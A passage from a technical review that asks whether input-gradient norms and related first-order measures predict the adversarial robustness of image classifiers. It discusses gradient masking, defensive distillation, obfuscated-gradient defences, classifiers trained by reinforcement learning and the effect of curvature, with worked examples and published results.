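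The PGD budget was 0.5% of the pixel range, or 1.3/255, about a sixth of 8/255. A small budget favours first-order measures because, in a Taylor expansion of the loss, the gradient term is proportional to $\epsilon$ and the curvature term to $\epsilon^2$. If the curvature stays constant and its term is 10% as large as the gradient term at a budget of 0.5%, it will be 63% as large at 8/255. A near-perfect relation at the smaller budget may therefore not hold at the larger one.

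### The same pictures at higher resolution

The square-root theorem predicts that larger images make networks more vulnerable. To test whether this holds for trained networks, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels a side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying each pixel into a block. They trained networks with the same number of parameters at each size, using PGD training of varying strength.

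Enlarging an image by copying pixels adds no information. A network could recover the original image by averaging each block of copies, and its gradient would then have the same $\ell_1$ norm at every image size, because each original pixel's derivative would be split equally among its copies. If the gradient norm grows with image size, the cause must be the network and its training rather than the images.

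The largest images have 64 times as many values as the originals, so the theorem predicts an eightfold increase in the average $\ell_1$ norm of the gradient, and the norm did rise in proportion to $\sqrt d$. Vulnerability rose with it, while accuracy on unperturbed images was the same at every size. Stronger PGD training slowed the growth and eventually removed it, at about the strength where accuracy began to fall. The relation between gradient norm and vulnerability was again close to linear, with the same slope up to 128 pixels and a slightly shallower one at 256. The researchers found much the same dependence on size when they shrank 256-pixel photographs from 12 merged ImageNet classes.

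Gao et al. (2026) derive the same rate from a different argument in *Feature Compression Is the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility in Neural Networks*. They prove that a network's robustness can be as low as $1/\sqrt d$ of the best possible classifier's, and report that trained networks, including ImageNet ones, closely match this result. They attribute the loss to feature compression, so we can't tell from the square-root growth alone which explanation of vulnerability is right.

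The resolution tests used a budget of only 0.08% of the pixel range, or 0.2/255, yet the damage formula was still too low by a factor of about two. The actual increase in loss divided by the budget is the average gradient norm between an image and its adversarial version. On the 256-pixel images, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the gradient norm at the original image was only about half this average, so the formula left out about as much of the damage as it included. This is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that the first-order term dominates. A gradient norm can rank networks correctly even when the terms it leaves out are large, so the good ranking isn't evidence that the networks are nearly linear.

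The size of the gradients also depends on whether one measures them on training or test images. As training went on, gradients on the training images shrank and stopped depending on image size, while gradients on test images grew. Someone who measures gradients on the training set could therefore conclude that a network is becoming more robust when it is becoming less robust.

### One training method, 6,466 designs

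Jung and colleagues instead kept the training fixed and varied the architecture. Each design in their catalogue, NAS-Bench-201, repeats a small module with six connections. Each connection is a 1-by-1 convolution, a 3-by-3 convolution, an averaging operation, a plain copy or nothing. That gives $5^6=15{,}625$ combinations, of which 6,466 are distinct. Every network had the same 200 epochs of training, with random flips and crops but no adversarial images.

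The designs differ considerably in robustness. Among the 408 networks with exactly two 3-by-3 convolutions and no 1-by-1 convolutions, which all have the same number of parameters, accuracy averaged over all attacks and budgets ranged from 21% to 40%.

Jung and colleagues computed the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian on ten batches of 256 images, before and after training, and compared how networks ranked by this norm and by robust accuracy. The two rankings agreed well under FGSM, and at small budgets under the other attacks. At larger budgets the agreement broke down, most clearly under APGD, the adaptive version of PGD. Ranking networks by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, a measure of curvature, gave much the same results.

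A search experiment in the same study shows that a single-step criterion can be badly misleading. Jung and colleagues ran several search algorithms to find architectures with either high clean accuracy or high accuracy under FGSM at 1/255. Each algorithm could look up 300 architectures. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies in percent for local search, the best algorithm, averaged over 100 runs. All attacks use the same budget.

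| Networks | Clean | FGSM | PGD | APGD | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best available in each column | 94.68 | 69.24 | 58.85 | 54.02 | 73.61 |
| Chosen for clean accuracy | 94.65 | 63.95 | 41.17 | 18.74 | 69.59 |
| Chosen for FGSM accuracy | 93.86 | 69.10 | 48.27 | 23.18 | 69.47 |

The search for high FGSM accuracy found networks within 0.2 points of the best possible FGSM accuracy but 31 points short of the best APGD accuracy. A search for small gradient norms wouldn't necessarily do as badly. The network most robust to APGD may have mediocre clean accuracy, and if so, a search for high FGSM accuracy would miss it, but a search for small gradients might not.

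The table also shows that PGD was a weak attack here. On the networks chosen for clean accuracy, it left 41% of images correctly classified, more than twice as many as APGD. One likely reason is the attack software's default step size of $\epsilon/30$. Forty steps of that size total $1.33\epsilon$, too little to cross the allowed range of $2\epsilon$. A measure that agrees with this PGD ranking may do so partly because it predicts where the search stalls.

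### Zero-cost proxies

In architecture search, researchers use zero-cost proxies to estimate how accurate a network will be after training. They compute these measures on the untrained network, often with one forward and one backward pass. Lukasik, Moeller and Keuper (2023), in *An Evaluation of Zero-Cost Proxies*, tested how well 15 such measures, including the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian, predict robust accuracy in the same catalogue. They fitted a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to 80% of the architectures and tested it on the rest.

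The score is $R^2$, the share of the variation in accuracy that the predictions explain. A score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than predicting the average every time, and a negative score is worse than that. The table compares a forest that uses all the proxies with one that uses only the proxy the full forest weighted most heavily. The attacks again have a budget of 1/255.

| Images and proxies | Clean | FGSM | PGD | APGD | Square |
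|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, all 15 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| CIFAR-10, top one | 0.84 | 0.41 | −0.31 | 0.002 | 0.16 |
| CIFAR-100, all 15 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| CIFAR-100, top one | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.28 | −0.004 |
| ImageNet16-120, all 15 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| ImageNet16-120, top one | 0.61 | −0.003 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.44 |

On CIFAR-10, a single proxy explained most of the variation in clean accuracy but none of the variation in accuracy under APGD. But on ImageNet16-120, a set of very small ImageNet images in 120 classes, accuracy under APGD was easier to predict than accuracy under FGSM.

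None of the single-proxy scores is for the Jacobian norm. The top proxy was usually jacov, which also uses the Jacobian but measures how strongly the Jacobians at different images correlate with one another, not how large they are. Otherwise it was nwot, which compares the sets of active ReLUs at different images, or snip, which estimates how much removing weights would change the loss. The greater weight the forest gave these proxies is only weak evidence that the Jacobian norm carried less information, because when several proxies overlap, a forest can give most of the weight to one and little to another that would do almost as well by itself.

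The scores for all 15 proxies are weaker evidence that gradients predict robustness than they appear. The proxies include the number of parameters and the number of arithmetic operations, and each design is defined by six choices among five options, so 15 numbers may come close to identifying it. The forest was also trained on the robust accuracies of about 5,170 other designs, many of which differ from the design being predicted by only one operation. It could therefore score well by interpolating between similar designs, even if gradients had little to do with robustness. Training it also requires attacking thousands of networks, which defeats much of the purpose of a measure meant to save compute.

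### Is the decline at large budgets a floor effect?

The breakdown that Jung and colleagues saw at large budgets might be due more to the networks than to the Jacobian norm. Without adversarial training, most networks have little accuracy left under a strong attack. Those chosen for clean accuracy were already down to 19% under APGD at 1/255, and at 8/255 many are probably close to zero. If a network gets 10 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images right, chance alone would change that count by about three. Rankings based on such small counts are mostly noise, so no measure could predict them reliably.

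A floor in accuracy can't explain everything, though. At a budget of 1/255, the networks still differ widely under APGD, with the best at 54%, yet the top proxy explains none of the variation on CIFAR-10. Lukasik and colleagues also report that the proxies' correlations stay fairly steady across budgets for a given attack and fall mainly as the attack gets harder, from FGSM to PGD to APGD. If the accuracies at large budgets were mostly noise, every correlation with them would be close to zero. Their plots show absolute values, so a correlation that changed sign between small and large budgets would also look steady, but that would still be a real pattern rather than noise.

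Jung and colleagues also compared the rankings across the three image collections. Under FGSM, designs that did well on one collection tended to do well on the others, but under the longer attacks the correlations between collections were close to zero or negative. Noise in scores near the minimum would produce correlations close to zero. Another possible explanation is that robustness to strong attacks depends less on the design than on what the network learns from a particular set of images, in which case no property of the design alone could predict it.

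The floor probably exaggerates the decline without being its only cause. The published accuracies make it possible to check this for the Jacobian norm itself, by removing the networks with almost no accuracy left at each budget and recomputing the norm's correlation.

### Fisher information

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*, propose a measure that combines the Jacobian with the network's confidence. The Fisher information matrix at an image $x$ is

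$$F(x)=\sum_k p_k\,\nabla_x\log p_k\,(\nabla_x\log p_k)^\top = J^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top\big)J ,$$

where $p$ is the vector of class probabilities and $J$ the Jacobian of the logits. For a small perturbation $\delta$, the quantity $\tfrac12\delta^\top F\delta$ approximates the KL divergence between the network's outputs before and after, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The largest eigenvalue of $F$, which equals its spectral norm, is therefore the sensitivity of the predicted probabilities in the worst direction. The main score of Zhang and colleagues is its average over the test images, with a lower value meaning a more robust network.

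They describe the measure as capturing second-order curvature. It does describe the curvature of the KL divergence, but it uses only first derivatives at the unperturbed image, so it is a first-order measure in the sense used here and can't detect a gradient that changes further away. Its link to the Jacobian norm is the bound

$$\|F\|_2\le 2\max_k p_k(1-p_k)\,\|J\|_2^2 .$$

Zhang and colleagues state this without the factor of 2, but that version fails for a network with one input and two logits, $x$ and $-x$. At $x=0$ the Fisher norm is 1, while their bound gives 0.5. In either form, the bound shrinks as the network becomes more confident. With the same Jacobian, it is 250 times lower when the top class has a probability of 0.999 than when two classes have 0.5 each. Zhang and colleagues take high confidence as a sign that the region is stable, but a network can be confident at one input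 and wrong a short distance away, so the measure is open to the same kind of masking as the loss gradient.

They attacked 500 images per network at a budget of 8/255 with 20-step PGD and the Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack, which searches for a small perturbation by gradient-based optimisation. They compared the Fisher norm with a local Lipschitz estimate and with CLEVER, a score based on gradients at points sampled around the image. The table below shows the results for four CIFAR-10 networks. A higher value in any column means a more vulnerable network.

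| Network | Fisher norm | Lipschitz estimate | CLEVER | CW success (%) | PGD success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 2.18 | 0.47 | 2.93 | 54.55 | 94.81 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.77 | 0.29 | 1.99 | 22.97 | 89.19 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.61 | 0.25 | 1.35 | 39.39 | 96.97 |
| VGG-16 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 1.11 | 14.29 | 55.95 |

The Fisher norm ranks the four networks in the same order as the two older measures, so this comparison gives no reason to prefer it. It orders one of the six pairs of networks wrongly under CW and two under PGD, which gives Kendall correlations of 0.67 and 0.33. Four networks are too few for either correlation to be strong evidence. A variant that averages the reciprocal of the Fisher norm matches the CW order exactly, but a random ordering would do so one time in 24.

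Zhang and colleagues set the PGD results aside because their networks had trained against CW and not against PGD. That reason is hard to accept for a measure whose main claimed advantage is that it doesn't depend on the attack. In their own comparison of an ordinary ResNet-18 with a CW-trained one, training cut the Fisher norm by 66%, from 2.38 to 0.82, and CW's success rate from 94% to 30%. PGD, another multi-step attack, still succeeded on 87% of the images. Someone who relied on the Fisher norm would have expected a large gain in robustness, but most of that gain disappeared under PGD.

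The measure is also slow to compute. It took 3.2 times as long as PGD on the CW-trained ResNet-18 for CIFAR-100, and 1.3 times as long on ViT-B/16. CLEVER took less than a third of PGD's time on ResNet-18.

Several other proposals from 2026 use more than the size of the gradient. *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (2026) uses the gradient's pattern. It turns an image and its input gradient into maps of where their structure lies, scores how well the maps match, and ranks networks by that score. Its hypothesis is that a robust network is sensitive mainly to stable structures in the image. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) combines the average gradient norm with measures of how much the gradient varies under small random noise and how far it turns between consecutive PGD steps. These added measures could detect a gradient that is small at the image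 and large nearby, but they require gradients at more than one point. Durgule tracks the loss and the gradient's direction through entire PGD runs, and cautions that even these more detailed measurements have to be interpreted differently depending on how the network was trained.

### Clean accuracy, range of networks and budget

Robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, and at a very small budget the two are almost the same. Suppose one network classifies 94% of unperturbed images correctly and another 70%, and an attack at 0.1/255 lowers these accuracies to 90% and 69%. The first network still looks more robust, although the attack caused four times as many new errors in it. Any measure that tracked clean accuracy would appear to predict robustness here. Jung and colleagues' smallest budget was 0.1/255, so some of the good correlations at small budgets could have arisen this way.

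Simon-Gabriel and colleagues avoid this ceiling because they count changes of class, whether or not the original prediction was right. But by this count, a network that gives every image the same label has no vulnerability. It also has no gradient, and very strong regularisation pushes networks in that direction. Over a wide range of moderate strengths, however, PGD training reduced gradients and vulnerability with little change in accuracy, so a loss of accuracy can't explain the relation between them in that range.

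The most convincing evidence comes from networks whose clean accuracy and gradient norm predicted opposite changes in robustness. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that, in networks with little or no PGD training, clean accuracy on the enlarged test images kept improving after about 50 epochs while the gradient norm rose. These networks became more vulnerable to attack, as the gradient norm predicted.

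They also trained 20 networks with each of three ways of shrinking the image inside a network: strided convolutions, max pooling and average pooling. Accuracies were very close, but the average-pooling networks were the most robust, as the theory predicts from their smaller gradients at initialisation. However, their gradients grew about tenfold during training, and they were more vulnerable than the theory implied. Gradients measured before training can therefore predict which networks are more robust but give a poor estimate of how robust they are.

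The strength of any correlation depends on the range of networks tested. A measure that is off by 30% can easily separate an unprotected network from a heavily regularised one with a tenth of the vulnerability, but not two networks that differ by 10%. The near-perfect curve of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues spans a wide range of regularisation strengths within one architecture. The architecture catalogue covers thousands of designs but only one kind of training. Neither shows how well a gradient norm would rank networks that differ in both architecture and training, as published defences usually do.

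The studies' different attack budgets don't fully explain their different results. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found their curve at 1.3/255, close to the 1/255 at which Lukasik and colleagues found single proxies nearly useless on CIFAR-10. It probably matters more that those proxies come from untrained networks and that none of the top ones measures the size of the input gradient. At 8/255, Jung and colleagues compared thousands of networks, but none with adversarial training, and Zhang and colleagues compared only four. If nearly all ordinary networks fail at that budget, comparing them reveals little, so a fair test would need many adversarially trained ones.

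## How can a network have small gradients and still be easy to attack?

The loss gradient shrinks as a network becomes more confident in the right answer, even if the decision boundary doesn't move. This is the simplest form of gradient masking, and multiplying the logits by a constant is enough to produce it.

### A change of scale

Take a network with two classes and write $m$ for its margin. The cross-entropy loss is $L=\log(1+e^{-m})$, and the chain rule gives

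$$\|\nabla_x L\|_2=\frac{\|\nabla_x m\|_2}{1+e^{m}}.$$

Suppose the margin on some image is 2 and the margin's gradient has norm 10. The loss gradient then has norm $10/(1+e^2) \approx 1.19$. Multiplying both logits by 10 raises the margin to 20 and the norm of its gradient to 100, but shrinks the norm of the loss gradient to about $2\times10^{-7}$. This scaling doesn't change the sign of the margin on any possible image, so every prediction and every adversarial distance stays the same.

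The rescaling also increases the norm of the logits' Jacobian tenfold, so two first-order measures of the same network move in opposite directions when neither should change. The margin divided by the norm of its gradient stays at 0.2, but only if the margin is computed from the logits. If it were computed from the softmax probabilities, the ratio would be 0.36 before the rescaling and about 2.4 million after it.

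The rescaling increases the loss gradient on misclassified images, which complicates averaging over a test set. Suppose 5% of the images have a margin of −2 and the rest have a margin of 2, and the margin's gradient has norm 10 on every image. After the rescaling, the loss gradient on the misclassified images rises from 8.8 to 100. The mean over all the images rises from 1.6 to 5, although the loss gradient has almost vanished on 95% of them.

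In exact arithmetic this wouldn't affect FGSM or PGD, which use only the direction of the gradient, but rounding can make them fail. In the example, the rescaled network gives the correct class a probability of $1-2\times10^{-9}$, which rounds to exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic. A program that computes the gradient from $1-p_y$ then gets zero, so the attack doesn't change the input.

### Defensive distillation

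Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a defence that turned out to work largely this way. They trained a network with its logits divided by a constant $T$, the temperature, before the softmax. They then trained a second network of the same size, at the same temperature, to reproduce the first one's output probabilities, and set $T$ back to 1 when it classified new images. On one network, the success rate of their attack fell from 95% to less than 0.5%, which they attributed to gradients shrinking by a factor of $10^{30}$. A year later, Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, reported that the defence also stopped FGSM.

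A network that trains with its logits divided by 100 learns to make them about 100 times larger, and they stay that large when the division is removed. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, measured the average $\ell_1$ norm of the logits at 5.8 for an ordinary digit classifier and 482 for a distilled one. They then adapted the original attack, which uses the Jacobian to pick a few pixels to change, mainly by dividing the logits by 100 again before computing gradients. This raised the attack's success rate on the distilled network from 0.45% to 96.4%. The adapted attack succeeded on 86% of images with an ordinary network, so distillation had not made the network any harder to fool.

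Carlini and Wagner's longer paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), introduced the Carlini–Wagner attacks, one for each of three measures of perturbation size. The attacks use the logits, which avoids the saturated softmax. They succeeded on every image against distilled networks for digits and CIFAR-10, with perturbations about as small as on ordinary networks. DeepFool had failed on the distilled networks because it took its gradients from the softmax outputs, and rescaling breaks that version of the ratio.

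A change of scale doesn't fully explain why FGSM fails on distilled networks. Dividing the logits by $T$ should completely undo such a change, yet FGSM still failed after the division, and Carlini and Wagner could not say why. Distillation must also have altered the function in some way that makes a single step less effective.

### A flat spot around the image

Dividing the margin by its gradient norm gives no protection if the function changes shape close to the image. Start from a linear margin of 2 that falls at a rate of 10 in the direction of a unit vector $u$, which puts the boundary at a distance of 0.2. Now flatten it near the image:

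$$m(x+\delta)=2-10\,s(\|\delta\|_2)\;u\cdot\delta ,$$

where $s$ is 0 up to a distance of 0.01, climbs to 1 by 0.02 and stays there. The adversarial distance is still exactly 0.2. The perturbation $0.2u$ works as before, and nothing shorter does because $s$ never exceeds 1. But every derivative at the image is zero, so the gradient norm is zero and the estimated distance is infinite. PGD started at the image never moves, while PGD started more than 0.02 away meets the full slope. No first-order measure can distinguish this network from one whose output is constant, since both have the same value and the same derivatives at the image.

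*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) showed that training can produce something similar. Training on single-step adversarial examples can lower a network's loss by making it robust, or by curving the loss surface near the training images so that the single step points in a useless direction. The paper examined an ImageNet network, Inception v3, trained this way with a variant of FGSM aimed at the least likely class. The table gives error rates in percent, with a budget of 16/256 for every attack.

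| Attack | Ordinary network | Single-step trained network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0 | 22.0 |
| Single step | 69.6 | 26.6 |
| Single step, made on another network (Inception v4) | 43.8 | 36.3 |
| Two steps | 86.3 | 58.3 |
| Random step, then one gradient step | 80.0 | 64.8 |

The last attack uses half the budget on a random step and the other half on one gradient step from the new point. On the single-step trained network, it beat the attack that used two gradients, so the gradient at the image was a worse direction for the first step than a random one.

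However, that gradient was larger than the ordinary network's, with an average norm of 0.17 compared with 0.10. Ranking the two networks by gradient norm would have made the trained one look more vulnerable, although it made fewer errors under every attack in the table. Training had damaged the gradient's direction. The average cosine between the single-step and multi-step perturbations was 0.02 for the trained network, compared with 0.13 for the ordinary one. Tramèr and colleagues reduced the damage by adding adversarial examples made on other, fixed networks, because the network being trained cannot weaken those examples.

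### Components with no useful gradient

Some designers hide the gradient by adding a component that has no usable derivative. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, call the result obfuscated gradients. They examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. These were all the accepted defences that claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the network but offered no mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and attacks adapted to these defences broke six completely and the other partly.

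Thermometer encoding, one such defence, replaces each pixel value with a string of zeros and ones, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A very small change to the pixel nearly always leaves the string unchanged, so the true derivative is zero almost everywhere, and any first-order measure computed from it would indicate perfect robustness. Athalye and colleagues kept the encoding when computing the network's output, but replaced it with a smooth ramp when computing gradients. An attack using these approximate gradients reduced accuracy to 0%. A first-order measure could use the same substitution, but its value would then depend on the ramp as well as on the network.

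Other defences randomise the image or the network. The gradient for one random draw may be a poor guide to the gradient for the next, so the attacker averages over several draws. One such defence switches off neurons at random. Its designers had tested it only against a single-step gradient attack, and a longer attack that averaged ten draws at each step reduced its accuracy to 0%. PixelDefend blocks the attack differently, by using a generative model to move each image towards more probable ones before classifying it. This calculation is so long that gradients vanish on the way back through it.

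The table compares the accuracy that each defence's designers reported with its accuracy under the adapted attack, in percent. Attacks on the input transformations used $\ell_2$ perturbations, and attacks on the other defences used $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of about 8/255.

| Defence | Images | Reported | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50 | 0 |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80 | 30 |
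| Input transformations, such as JPEG compression | ImageNet | over 60 | 0 |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8 | 0 |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46 | 9 |

The two defences that didn't depend on obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training. The network of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy at 8/255. Adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training lowered that accuracy, probably because the encoded network was trained against an attack too weak to make it much more robust.

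### When the measure and the attack fail together

Several of these defences had withstood multi-step attacks in their designers' tests. PGD recomputes the gradient at each step, but this doesn't help if the gradients along its path are zero or misleading. The same faulty gradients can then make the network look robust under both the first-order measure and the attack, so agreement between the two isn't evidence that the network is robust.

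In a study that correlates gradient norms with accuracy under PGD, a network with small, masked gradients would fit the trend and strengthen the correlation. Defensive distillation would have seemed to support first-order measures, because its gradients vanished and the attack used to test it almost always failed.

A poor attack can also hide a real relation. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) describes a case from privacy research, where attackers try to reconstruct a network's training data. Networks that resist adversarial examples seemed to leak more of this data, but some newer privacy defences appeared to break the pattern. Once the researchers adapted the attack to each defence, the same predictors based on adversarial robustness worked substantially better on defences not used to fit them.

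Running an attack for more steps helps in some cases, but not when the gradient is exactly zero. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) compares several defences at between 10 and 500 attack steps. The accuracy of two earlier methods, MART and UIAT, drops sharply as the number of steps grows, so a ten-step test would overstate their robustness. The method the paper proposes holds up better, though its designers ran the comparison themselves.

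### Signs of masking

Athalye and colleagues list five results that should make a researcher suspect the attack before crediting the defence.

- A single-step attack succeeds more often than a multi-step one. The longer search has probably got stuck.
- An attack without access to the network's gradients beats one that has them. The better-informed attacker could always have used the same perturbation.
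- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images. It could have replaced the image with one from another class.
- Random sampling within the budget, with 100,000 points or more, finds adversarial examples that the gradient-based attack missed.
- A much larger budget barely increases the attack's success.

Thermometer encoding showed the second sign in its designers' results. An adversarially trained network that used the encoding was 80% accurate under their direct attack but 67% accurate on adversarial examples transferred from another network.

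*Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) checks for gradient masking during training by comparing the average loss on FGSM examples with that on PGD examples. The two losses stay close throughout PGD training, but in single-step training a large gap opens when the network begins to mask its gradient.

Masking can occur without these signs. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) make this point in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, objecting that researchers had begun to treat the five signs as a sufficient test, especially for defences that inject random noise. Masking can also occur in ordinary adversarial training. According to the literature review *Auto-ART* (2026), Li and colleagues traced inflated robustness scores for TRADES, a common form of adversarial training, to masking that some training settings trigger. The review still classes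 the detection of masking as an unsettled problem. All the usual checks also require running attacks or sampling many points, so they use much of the computation that a first-order measure is supposed to save.

### Classifiers trained by reinforcement learning

*Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (June 2026) is a good test case because it reports enough attacks to check one against another. It compares image classifiers trained by reinforcement learning with ones that had ordinary supervised training. In reinforcement learning, the network picks a label, at random half the time, and earns a reward if the label is right. On CIFAR-10, a six-layer network had a clean accuracy of 88.5% with reinforcement learning and 90.7% with supervised training. Under $\ell_2$ PGD with a budget of 7 and 250 steps, its accuracy was 55.8% with reinforcement learning and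 5.0% with supervised training.

Under $\ell_\infty$ PGD the advantage nearly disappears. It is at most 4 percentage points at budgets from 2/255 to 16/255, and at 2/255 the supervised network is slightly ahead. The study's explanation is that reinforcement learning disturbs the relative sizes of the gradient's entries. An $\ell_2$ attack uses those relative sizes, but $\ell_\infty$ PGD discards them because it keeps only the sign of each entry.

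But the $\ell_\infty$ results show that the $\ell_2$ accuracies are far too high. A CIFAR-10 perturbation that changes every pixel value by at most 8/255 has an $\ell_2$ length of at most 1.74, so an $\ell_2$ attacker with a budget of 2 could use it too. Accuracy at an $\ell_2$ budget of 2 therefore can't exceed accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ PGD at 8/255. The table applies this argument to each $\ell_2$ budget, using the largest tested $\ell_\infty$ budget that fits inside it. Accuracies are in percent.

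| $\ell_2$ budget | Supervised, $\ell_2$ PGD | Supervised, upper limit | Reinforcement, $\ell_2$ PGD | Reinforcement, upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 53.86 | 72.98 | 71.17 | 71.88 |
| 1 | 25.37 | 47.93 | 70.11 | 49.28 |
| 2 | 17.59 | 13.35 | 69.05 | 15.76 |
| 3.5 | 14.26 | 0.29 | 65.52 | 4.18 |
| 7 | 5.00 | 0.29 | 55.77 | 4.18 |

At a budget of 7, the $\ell_2$ attack missed adversarial examples on at least half of the test images for the network trained by reinforcement learning. It was too weak even for the supervised network, whose measured accuracy exceeds its limit at budgets of 2 and above. The same attack left an ordinary ResNet-18, a larger network, with 46% accuracy, and a pretrained one with 68%. The study attributes these accuracies to the architecture, but a budget of 7 lets the attack change every pixel value by about 32/255 on average, and no ordinary network is likely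 to withstand that.

The results clearly show two of the five signs of masking. Raising the budget from 0.5 to 2 lowered the accuracy of the network trained by reinforcement learning by only two points. Examples made on the supervised network cut the reinforcement-learning network's accuracy to 8.3%, while the direct attack only cut it to 55.8%.

It is less clear why the $\ell_2$ attack fails. The cosine between successive attack gradients is about 0.8 on the supervised network and about −0.2 on the network trained with reinforcement learning, so the attack may be stepping back and forth on the second network without making progress. A safeguard against division by zero could also contribute. An $\ell_2$ step divides the gradient by its length, and software usually sets a minimum for that divisor. If the gradient's length is below the minimum, the step can shrink to almost nothing, while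 a step based on the gradient's sign would still be full size. This second explanation is only a guess, because it would require very confident predictions on many images, and the study reports that reinforcement learning made predictions less confident on average.

A gradient-free attack should show whether the robustness is real, and the study reports nearly equal accuracies after Square Attack, 12.0% for reinforcement learning and 11.6% for supervised training. These may not be results for Square Attack alone. The scores for AutoAttack's four components never rise from one to the next, and the second and third are identical, which suggests that each score is the accuracy remaining after all the attacks so far. If so, Square Attack lowered each network's accuracy by about two percentage points by succeeding on images that the gradient-based attacks had missed. Adaptive PGD with cross-entropy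 had already narrowed the gap between the networks to 1.3 points, so the gradients were usable.

The average gradient norm at the unperturbed images was 1.95 with reinforcement learning and 2.16 with supervised training. Norms this similar would predict about equal robustness, and the two networks were about equally robust under the stronger attacks. For this pair, the first-order measure predicted robustness better than 250 steps of $\ell_2$ PGD did.

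The study also combined both reinforcement learning and supervised training with adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, reinforcement learning still had an advantage that appears real. Its accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ PGD at 8/255 was 38.5%, compared with 25.1% for supervised training, and a 13-point gap remained after Square Attack. On CIFAR-100, the gap after Square Attack was about one point.

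## How does curvature make first-order predictions fail?

An input gradient can be accurate and free of masking and still predict far less damage than a multi-step attack causes, because it describes how the loss changes only at the image itself. Curvature is the rate at which the gradient changes as the input moves away from that image. If the gradient changes within the perturbation budget, an attacker who recomputes it at every step can cause damage that the original gradient does not predict.

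### The second-order term

The damage formula uses only the gradient term in the Taylor expansion of the loss. Including the next term gives

$$L(x+\delta)\approx L(x)+\nabla_x L(x)\cdot\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta ,$$

where $H$ is the Hessian of the loss, with entries $\partial^2 L/\partial x_i\,\partial x_j$.

Suppose an image has two pixels, and changing them by $d_1$ and $d_2$ changes the loss by $d_1+40d_1d_2$. The attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.1. The gradient at the image is $(1,0)$, so the damage formula predicts a rise of 0.1. FGSM changes only the first pixel, because the derivative with respect to the second is zero, and the loss rises by exactly 0.1. PGD with steps of 0.025 also changes only the first pixel in its first step, but after that step the derivative with respect to the second pixel is no longer zero.

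| Step | $d_1$ | $d_2$ | Gradient at this point | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | (1, 0) | 0 |
| 1 | 0.025 | 0 | (1, 1) | 0.025 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.025 | (2, 2) | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.075 | 0.05 | (3, 3) | 0.225 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.075 | (4, 4) | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | (5, 4) | 0.5 |

No attack within the budget can raise the loss by more than 0.5. The damage formula and FGSM gave exactly the same value, which was too low by a factor of five.

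Curvature can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a second network has no curvature and its loss rises by $3d_1$. Its gradient is three times as long as the first network's, so it ranks as more vulnerable by gradient norm. That ranking is correct for budgets below 0.05. Above 0.05 the first network is more vulnerable. At 0.1, its loss can rise by up to 0.5, compared with 0.3 for the second network.

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measure the size of this problem with the linearisation error, the largest gap within the budget between the true loss and its first-order approximation:

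$$\gamma(\epsilon,x)=\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\big|L(x+\delta)-L(x)-\nabla_x L(x)\cdot\delta\big| .$$

If $D$ is the largest rise in loss that an attacker can cause, then

$$\epsilon\|\nabla_x L\|_*-\gamma\;\le\;D\;\le\;\epsilon\|\nabla_x L\|_*+\gamma .$$

The upper limit follows from a bound that Qin and colleagues prove. The lower limit holds because the perturbation with the largest first-order predicted damage must raise the loss by at least that prediction minus $\gamma$. The linearisation error $\gamma$ therefore limits how far the true damage can be from the formula's prediction. In the two-pixel example, $\gamma$ is 0.4 and the true damage is at the top of the allowed range. Finding $\gamma$ requires a search through the whole perturbation budget, for which Qin and colleagues used 50 steps of PGD, so it takes about as much computation as the attack.

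Curvature also affects the adversarial distance. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, a later paper by the designers of DeepFool, analyse a two-class network whose loss is close to quadratic around the image. Let $g$ be the input gradient, $c$ the rise in loss that changes the class, and $\nu$ the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which is the curvature in the direction where the loss bends upwards most sharply. The $\ell_2$ adversarial distance is then at least

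$$\frac{\|g\|_2}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{\|g\|_2^2}}-1\right),$$

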